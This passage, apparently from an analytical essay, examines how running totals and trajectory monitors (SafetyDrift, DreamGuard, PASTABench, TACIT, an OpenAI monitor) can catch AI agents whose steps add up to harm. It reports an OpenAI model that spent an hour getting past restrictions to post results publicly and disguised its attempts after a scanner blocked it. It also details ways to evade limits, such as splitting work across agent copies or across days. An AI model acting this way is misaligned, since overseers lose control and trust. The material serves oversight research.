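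The formula used to add up the steps determines when approval is required. If the database's owner requires approval before the total passes 4, plain addition allows 40 queries without approval and advanced composition allows 51. Plain addition is better with few queries, because at these settings advanced composition gives a lower total only from the 29th query on.

Instead of stopping, designers who expect more questions can add more noise to each answer from the start. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) shows that, to keep the total privacy loss fixed over k answers, the noise per answer must grow in proportion to k under basic composition, but only to √k under advanced composition.

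This discount mostly doesn't apply to an agent's other actions, because it depends on noise that the designers add themselves, independently each time, so they know how the errors behave. An agent's mistakes are not independent. If the agent treats its first $45 refund as a precedent, the next 399 tend to err in the same direction, and simply adding them up gives the right total.

### The $10,000 rule

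American banks have to report large cash transactions to the government, and the regulation deals with people who use several small ones. The current version, in eCFR's *Aggregation*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations and up to date as of 13 August 2026, tells banks to treat several cash transactions as one if they

- bring in, or pay out, more than $10,000 in total during one business day, and
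- are "by or on behalf of any person", as far as the bank knows.

All of a bank's domestic branches count together. A deposit made at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day. Crossing the limit leads to a report, but the customer does not have to wait for anyone's permission, so this is a precedent for adding up small steps but not for requiring approval.

A customer who wants to avoid the report can deposit $9,900 today and $9,900 tomorrow. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the system, says banks do not have to add these deposits together because they fall on different days. The customer may still have committed a crime, because a separate statute, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it illegal to split up transactions to evade the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. FFIEC, a council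 of American bank regulators, explains that the offence covers transactions over any number of days and banks, even if the customer never passes $10,000 at one bank on one day.

People can evade a rule that only counts by staying just below the limit, so the law also prohibits staying below it for the purpose of evasion. That prohibition does little to control the refund agent, which wasn't trying to evade anything and can't be deterred by the threat of prison. Even if the agent postponed the 112th refund until the next morning, it might only be following the instruction to stay under $5,000 a day.

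Officials still disagree about where to set the limit. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that members of Congress want to raise a threshold that dates from 1970. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Bessent said in September that the Treasury might raise it and consider how long a bank has known the customer. But the Treasury has lowered the threshold for some businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) explains that money services businesses there, such as check cashers, must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until 1 March 2027 because of the risk that drug cartels use these businesses.

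### What a running total needs

Any rule that adds up small steps must specify a unit to count in, a period to count over, and whose steps it adds together. Existing rules, including the cap that Ray used as an example of a rule for agents, specify these differently.

| Rule | What it counts | Over what period | Whose steps it adds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese wall | Companies whose files someone has opened | No end, or until the conflict of interest has passed | One human user |
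| Differential privacy | Privacy loss, ε | No end, since losses do not expire | Everyone who queries the database |
| Currency reporting | Dollars in cash | One business day | The person who makes the transactions, or for whom others make them |
| Ray's cap on transfers | Money | One day | Everything the agent sends to one recipient |

The last column matters because Ray's cap would not have stopped the 400 refunds, which went to 400 different customers at $45 each. The shop needs to total the money leaving its own account.

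### The period

If the refund agent spreads its refunds over four days, it pays out $4,500 a day and never reaches the $5,000 daily limit, though the shop still loses $18,000. A limit of $5,000 a week would catch this, but it would also stop the agent in an ordinary week of small complaints. No single period suits both a sudden burst of refunds and a slow loss, so the shop would probably want two limits, a daily one and a higher monthly one.

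Agents work around the clock, so if the total restarts at midnight, an agent could also pay out $4,995 just before midnight and another $4,995 just after without needing approval. Counting over the previous 24 hours would prevent this. The problem is smaller for banks, because a customer has to bring in the cash in person.

A single session is the easiest period to program for adding up an agent's steps, but it is a poor choice. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, for example, limits what an agent can combine within one session. If a user closes the window and opens another, a total that covers only the session returns to zero, even though the customer records the agent saved to a shared folder are still there.

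### Whose steps to add together

Brewer and Nash insisted that their rule apply to the human user. If the computer treated each combination of user and program as a separate user, an analyst could read Oil Company A's files through one program and Oil Company B's through another. Sandhu concluded that unless each person has a single identity in the system, there is "little scope for enforcing aggregation policies".

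Banks have the same difficulty with companies. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) tells them to presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even if they have the same owner. The bank can drop the presumption if the facts suggest otherwise, for instance if the businesses share staff and an address or pay each other's bills. In FinCEN's example, two companies linked in this way deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, and the bank has to report $11,000.

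Agents are much easier to multiply than companies. Suppose the shop runs ten copies of its refund agent and each handles 40 parcels. Each copy pays out $1,800, far below the limit, and the shop again loses $18,000. The ten copies may share one password, or one copy may hold several, so the shop can't rely on passwords to tell them apart. An agent also can't build up a good record the way a bank's long-standing customer can. The shop might raise the limit for an agent that has made no mistakes in a year, and the developer might replace the underlying model the next day under the same name.

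The phrase "on behalf of" avoids most of this problem. All ten copies work for the shop, so the shop can add up their refunds without deciding whether they are one agent or ten. The simplest way is to keep the total in the payment system, which every refund has to pass through. Differential privacy works the same way when the total is kept for the whole database. Two analysts who each use 5 units of the privacy budget have together used 10, whether or not they know each other.

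OpenAI's agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through their message board, but only about 60 each. A limit of 100 per agent would not have stopped the average agent, but together they would likely have reached a limit on the shared server's total traffic.

But a company can keep a total only for systems it controls. The currency rule applies to what a bank knows, and one bank does not know about a deposit at another. Similarly, if someone splits a job between agents from two AI companies, each company has half the record. Even if the companies pooled their records, they would still have to work out that the two accounts belonged to the same person.

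### The unit

Money is easy to add up. A company can also count other things that leave it, such as emails to new addresses or rows of customer data, but a row count is a rougher measure of harm because exposing a medical complaint is worse than exposing a name.

The obvious extension is to give every kind of action a number of risk points and require approval when the total reaches a limit. This cannot work for harm that comes from a combination. Say that reading customer records costs r points, emailing an outsider costs s, and the gate closes at L. To catch the feedback leak, the gate has to close after one read and one email:

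r + s ≥ L.

The agent should still be able to read records twice without emailing anyone, and to send two emails without reading any records:

2r < L and 2s < L.

Adding these two and dividing by 2 gives r + s < L, which contradicts the first requirement, so no choice of points works. A total also doesn't depend on order, but the leak happens only if the reading comes first. The shop needs Schneider's machine to catch combinations and a sum to catch accumulation. It can run both at once, since monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules together.

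Neither helps much with a program that gets slightly less secure with each edit, because nobody has a unit for measuring that loss. An engineer could count known vulnerabilities, but that count can miss a deleted safeguard, as it did for Chen and colleagues. The number of lines changed is easy to count but is a poor measure of lost security, because deleting one line can remove a password check. If no count works, the remaining option is an estimate, such as a model's prediction of how likely the work is to end in harm.

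## Can a monitor tell in time that a sequence is turning harmful?

An agent that has copied customers' home addresses into a working file has not harmed anyone yet. A monitor that could estimate how likely the agent is to leak them could stop the work or alert a person. This helps only if the alarm comes before the agent emails the addresses out and false alarms are rare enough that people still check each one carefully.

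Dhodapkar and Pishori, who devised the customer feedback example, built a monitor of this kind called SafetyDrift. It keeps a short record of what the agent has done, as a fixed rule with memory does, but uses that record to predict what will happen next.

### How SafetyDrift estimates risk

The monitor keeps track of three things:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far: none, public, internal, sensitive, or credentials such as passwords.
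- Tool power is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
- Reversibility is whether anyone could undo its actions fully, partly or not at all.

Together these give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states. Twelve rules map each state to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. Data exposure and tool power never fall, because an agent that has read a password cannot undo having read it. In the feedback task, reading the customer records moves the agent from safe to mild, and saving them to a file leaves it there. Emailing the agency moves it straight to violated, because the agent has combined sensitive data, network access and an irreversible action.

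To find out how agents move between levels, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in simulated environments. There were ten tasks each in data handling, system administration, debugging, and research and communication. They ran each task five to ten times, which produced 357 trajectories averaging 8.3 steps. From 285 of these, they estimated the chance of each move in a single step:

| Current level | Safe next | Mild next | Elevated next | Critical next | Violated next |
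|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 74% | 13% | Under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The monitor treats these moves as a Markov chain, which means that the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. Longer forecasts then follow by multiplication. An agent at the mild level can reach a violation within two steps by going there at once, by staying mild and then going there, or by passing through elevated:

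0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.235.

If P is the table written as a matrix, the chance of a violation within h steps is the entry of Pʰ in the row for the current level and the column for "violated". An agent at the mild level has a 46.3 percent chance of a violation within five steps.

The Markov assumption is not strictly true. The researchers' statistical test rejected it, and they predicted the next level more accurately when they used the previous level as well as the current one (81.6 percent instead of 75.3). But a monitor that used both levels caught the same share of violations with the same false alarm rate, so they kept the simpler monitor.

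### Points of no return

In the pooled table, an agent at the critical level has only a 29.5 percent chance of a violation within five steps, which is lower than the chance for an agent at the mild level. This is because the mild level is especially common in research and communication tasks, and every run of those tasks ended in a violation. The researchers therefore made a separate table for each kind of task.

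They called a level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps was above 85 percent. The name is misleading, because someone can still stop the agent at that level, before it sends the email that nobody can take back.

| Kind of task | Runs that ended in a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps | Points of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated | Mild and elevated |
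| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% | None |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Under 5% from any level | None |
| Debugging | 2 of 67 | Under 5% from any level | None |

The researchers tested the monitor on the remaining 72 trajectories, 38 with a violation and 34 without. They compared it with a rule that flags network tools and risky code, and with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, which judged one step at a time.

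| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 44.7% | 55.9% |
| Claude Haiku, no memory | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |

SafetyDrift raised its alarms an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Giving Haiku some memory made it flag more runs of both kinds. This fits the earlier finding that a check can have the record and still fail to detect where the steps are leading.

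### What the score measures

These results are less impressive than they look, because the same rules produced both the monitor's forecasts and the labels it had to predict. Fixed rules labeled 85 percent of the steps from the tool's name and the sensitivity of the files, and Haiku labeled the rest. The classifier does not check what an email contains, so if the agent reads the records and then sends the agency a harmless one-page summary, the rules count a violation, just as they do if it sends the addresses. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of violations in communication tasks. The monitor would also raise an alarm when the agent did the job the company wanted done.

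The three entries also don't record the order of events. If the agent emails the agency a blank form and then reads the customer records, its tool power is already at "network" when its data exposure rises to "sensitive". The rules therefore rate it as critical, even though no customer data has left the company.

A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start, and no others, would probably have scored as well as SafetyDrift without looking at the agent's steps. The researchers kept the proportions of each kind of task and outcome in the test set, so it should contain about 20 communication runs, all with violations, and 20 data-handling runs, 16 with violations. Flagging those 40 runs would catch 36 of the 38 violations (94.7 percent) and wrongly flag 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8 percent), exactly matching SafetyDrift's score. The test therefore doesn't show that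 watching the agent works better than just knowing what kind of task it has.

All of this evidence comes from simulation, and nearly all of it from one model. The researchers ran 19 more trajectories with Haiku and found similar rates, but Anthropic made both models and the tasks were the same.

### Does every agent eventually do harm?

The paper claims that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. This follows from the table, in which an agent at the critical level has a 93 percent chance of staying there at each step. Its chance of avoiding a violation for n more steps is therefore 0.93ⁿ, which is less than 3 percent after 50 steps and approaches zero as n grows.

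But the table has no level for "task finished". Suppose, with an invented figure, that an agent at the critical level also had a 13 percent chance of finishing at each step. Its chance of ever reaching a violation would then be

0.07 / (0.07 + 0.13) = 35 percent.

In the study, 171 of the 357 trajectories ended without a violation. The paper attributes the certainty of a violation to data exposure and tool power never falling, but this only keeps the risk from falling without making it rise. For example, an agent whose only tool reads files could work forever without sending anything to anyone.

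The 7 percent chance of moving from critical to violated is an average across different tasks, which adds to the problem. An agent repairing a server does not take on the risks of one that writes to clients just because it runs longer. Dhodapkar and Pishori do caution that real agents finish and stop, and that the useful figure is the chance of a violation within a task's expected length.

### Most alarms would be false

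More than half of the test trajectories contained a violation, so 36 of SafetyDrift's 40 alarms were correct. Ordinary work is presumably much safer. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks and 1 percent of them turn harmful. At the same rates, the monitor would produce

true alarms: 100 × 0.947 ≈ 95

false alarms: 9,900 × 0.118 ≈ 1,168.

Only about one alarm in thirteen would be real. In general, if p is the share of tasks that turn harmful, d the share of those the monitor catches and f the share of safe tasks it flags,

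P(harm | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The monitor would still be useful, because people could review 1,263 tasks instead of 10,000 and have a chance to stop 95 of the 100 harmful ones. With Haiku judging each step in isolation, only one alarm in 73 would be real. But even with this monitor, a reviewer who has just dismissed twelve false alarms may not look closely at the next one.

The 11.8 percent false alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from only 34 safe runs. The researchers' 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 27 percent. At 5 percent, one alarm in 6 would be real, and at 27 percent, one in 29. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 percent of safe tasks. Thirty-four safe runs are too few to establish a rate that low, even if none of them triggered an alarm.

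Long tasks make this harder because false alarms accumulate. If a monitor has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each step, it will interrupt 21 percent of harmless 24-step tasks and almost all harmless 1,000-step tasks. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) address this by setting the alarm threshold for whole trajectories. They find the highest risk score in each safe trajectory, then choose a threshold that few of those scores reach.

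DreamGuard is a small neural network that can allow, hold or block an action. Lin and colleagues trained it on SafetyDrift's data, where it caught 96.3 percent of unsafe trajectories and flagged 3.7 percent of safe ones. With the same thresholds, it flagged 9.8, 13.6 and 29.4 percent of safe trajectories on three other benchmarks. On the benchmark with the 9.8 percent rate, it caught 77.2 percent of unsafe trajectories, but only 34.8 percent before the first hazardous step. Those three benchmarks mostly contain immediate dangers such as prompt injection, so there may have been little to detect in advance. Still, a company's own tasks would also differ from the training data, so the company could not assume that its false alarm rate would be 3.7 percent.

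### When to interrupt

An alarm can also come too early. If a monitor stops the feedback agent as soon as it opens the database, no addresses will leak, but the company won't get its summary either.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, measured this with 1,139 simulated trajectories, each with a window for a good interruption. The window opens at the first visible sign of risk and closes just before the step that causes irreversible harm:

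t_signal ≤ t_interrupt < t_trigger.

In one example, an agent is managing files. The window opens when the system reports that some are tagged "critical asset" and closes when the agent skips the confirmation and deletes them all.

The researchers tested 16 language models as monitors. GPT-4o did best, interrupting inside the window and naming the right kind of risk in 40.74 percent of trajectories. On average, the models interrupted 46.61 percent of trajectories too early and only 0.44 percent too late. The figure for late interruptions is probably too low, because the results list none for Llama-3.1-8B, yet a case study describes that model failing to act before an overloaded audio device began to smoke.

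Many early interruptions seem to be reactions to particular words. In a flight-booking task, Llama stopped the agent at a normal payment step in round 2, while GPT-4o waited until a mismatched name appeared in round 6. When Sun and colleagues replaced words such as "transfer" and "knife" with blander ones throughout the benchmark, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early interruptions moved into the right window. They take this as evidence that the model can follow a developing risk without obvious keywords. It also suggests that the keywords had triggered those early interruptions.

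The benchmark has no harmless tasks, so it can't measure how often monitors raise false alarms on ordinary work. The researchers also hid the user's instructions, so the monitors couldn't check whether anyone had asked for a payment or a deletion. GPT-4o's first place is hard to interpret because it also wrote the first set of labels for where each window began and ended, though a second model and human reviewers checked those labels. All 16 models were fairly old by September 2026, and newer ones may do better.

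PASTABench's monitors decide after each round, when the action has already run. An approval gate can hold the last email before it is sent, so it needs no early warning if it can recognize that the email is harmful. Early warning matters more when the harm builds up without an obvious last step, or when a person needs time to work out what is happening.

Looking further ahead can also make a monitor miss more. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether agents would fail at their tasks and varied how many steps ahead the monitor looked. Longer forecasts gave earlier warnings but caught fewer failures on some benchmarks. With a threshold meant to flag 10 percent of successful runs, the monitor caught 56.1 to 93.0 percent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. However, failing a task is not the same as causing harm. In one set of customer service tasks, the researchers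 found that 21 of 265 successful runs had broken a rule.

Judging single actions accurately may not change how a task ends. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the best guard model judged 79.9 percent of single actions correctly. Without a guard, the agent completed 37.8 percent of full tasks unsafely. Adding the guard reduced that share only modestly and did not increase the share completed safely.

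### Reading a model's internal states

The monitors described so far evaluate what an agent does and writes. Another approach uses the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. These can contain information that never appears in the model's answer.

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *AGENT SAFETY FROM WITHIN*, tested three existing guard models on 180 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in each pair had identical messages and ended with the same tool call, but in the unsafe one the tool's description lacked information, such as which field should receive the user's password. The guards' scores identified the unsafe trajectory no better than chance. But a simple measurement of the guards' internal states ranked the unsafe trajectory higher in up to 94 percent of pairs.

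Jiao and Anderson then built a detector called TACIT. Its simplest version computes

score = σ(u · x + c),

where x is the list of numbers from one layer of a model, u and c are weights learned from labeled trajectories, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. Across six benchmarks, this version averaged 80.7 on macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories. A more elaborate version reached 86.2, compared with 62.3 for the best existing open guard model.

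Most of that advantage disappeared on unfamiliar data. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the elaborate version averaged 65.7 and the best guard 61.1. On one benchmark, TACIT's score fell from 86.5 to 48.3. TACIT seems to have learned more about how each benchmark labels trajectories as unsafe than about harm in general.

TACIT also has no direct access to a plan that the agent has kept out of its record, because it feeds that record to a separate, smaller model and measures that model's internal states rather than the agent's. A developer might apply the same technique to the agent itself, which would be valuable for a model like Astra that reveals less in its chain of thought, but this study does not test that. It also does not test whether TACIT can warn of harm in advance, because TACIT scores only complete trajectories.

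### Monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a monitor, in actual use, that checks whole trajectories. OpenAI had developed a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that the usual tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post some results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions for a public programming challenge, which said to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a way past restrictions that should have prevented this. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. A monitor that recognized the repeated attempts to get past the restrictions might have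 had most of that hour to stop the model before it posted the results.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt, and the model disguised its next one. The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner, so someone who read that step alone would have had good reason to object. OpenAI nevertheless presents this as an example of steps that look acceptable one at a time.

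OpenAI then added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no detection or false alarm rates. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. Only a timeout kept the command from running. OpenAI describes the first version as "deliberately conservative" and says it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a problem.

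### What a person can do with an alarm

A president asked to authorize a nuclear launch knows what approval would do. An alarm about an agent only forecasts harm, and SafetyDrift's forecast does not specify what kind. Someone who receives one is more like an officer on an early-warning crew, who has to decide whether a signal indicates a real attack. If the recipient ignores the alarm, the agent may continue.

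The person reviewing an alarm can check facts such as which files the agent has read, what it is asking to do next and whether the task requires it, but can't easily check a claim that the work has an 85 percent chance of ending badly. If they stop the agent, the company doesn't learn whether the alarm was right unless engineers let copies of the agent continue in a simulation.

People are not very good at checking even the facts. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw a programming agent whose work sometimes contained defects that produced no visible error. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. They had run generic checks that could not have revealed it, or had misread evidence of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find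 errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

A better alert might make the job easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that it name the outcome at stake, ask a question someone can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one and explain why the system cannot decide alone. For the feedback task, the alert could read: "The agent has saved 4,000 home addresses and may email the agency. Should it send only the summary?" The user can answer without estimating probabilities. They can also correct the agent and let it finish, much as the monitor for harmful conversations steers an assistant instead of only stopping it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a related test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not mention to the user and point to evidence the user can verify.

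The agent also has to wait for the answer. SafetyDrift's 3.7 steps of warning may last only a few seconds, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a rejection may arrive too late if the agent keeps working. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. But an agent that works for days would need to pause automatically.

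Pausing an agent usually only delays its work, while launching missiles on a false warning could start a nuclear war. A company can therefore tolerate far more false alarms than a nuclear command can, but it will also have far more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can do worse than one that sends five, because of approval fatigue. This result comes from a model of reviewers' behavior, not an experiment with people, although Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline.

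A second check could remove many false alarms before anyone sees them. Suppose, with invented figures, that it confirms 90 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones. In the company with 10,000 tasks, about 85 real alarms and 58 false ones would remain, so a person would review 143 alarms instead of 1,263, and most would be real. However, the second check would also discard about ten real alarms before anyone saw them.

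Using two checks works only if they make different mistakes, as satellites and radars do in missile warning. Two language models that read the same record may make the same mistake, so a better second check for the feedback agent would open the attachment and search it for addresses. That check can run only when the agent tries to send the email, at which point the person reviewing the alarm can look at the file and the named recipient.
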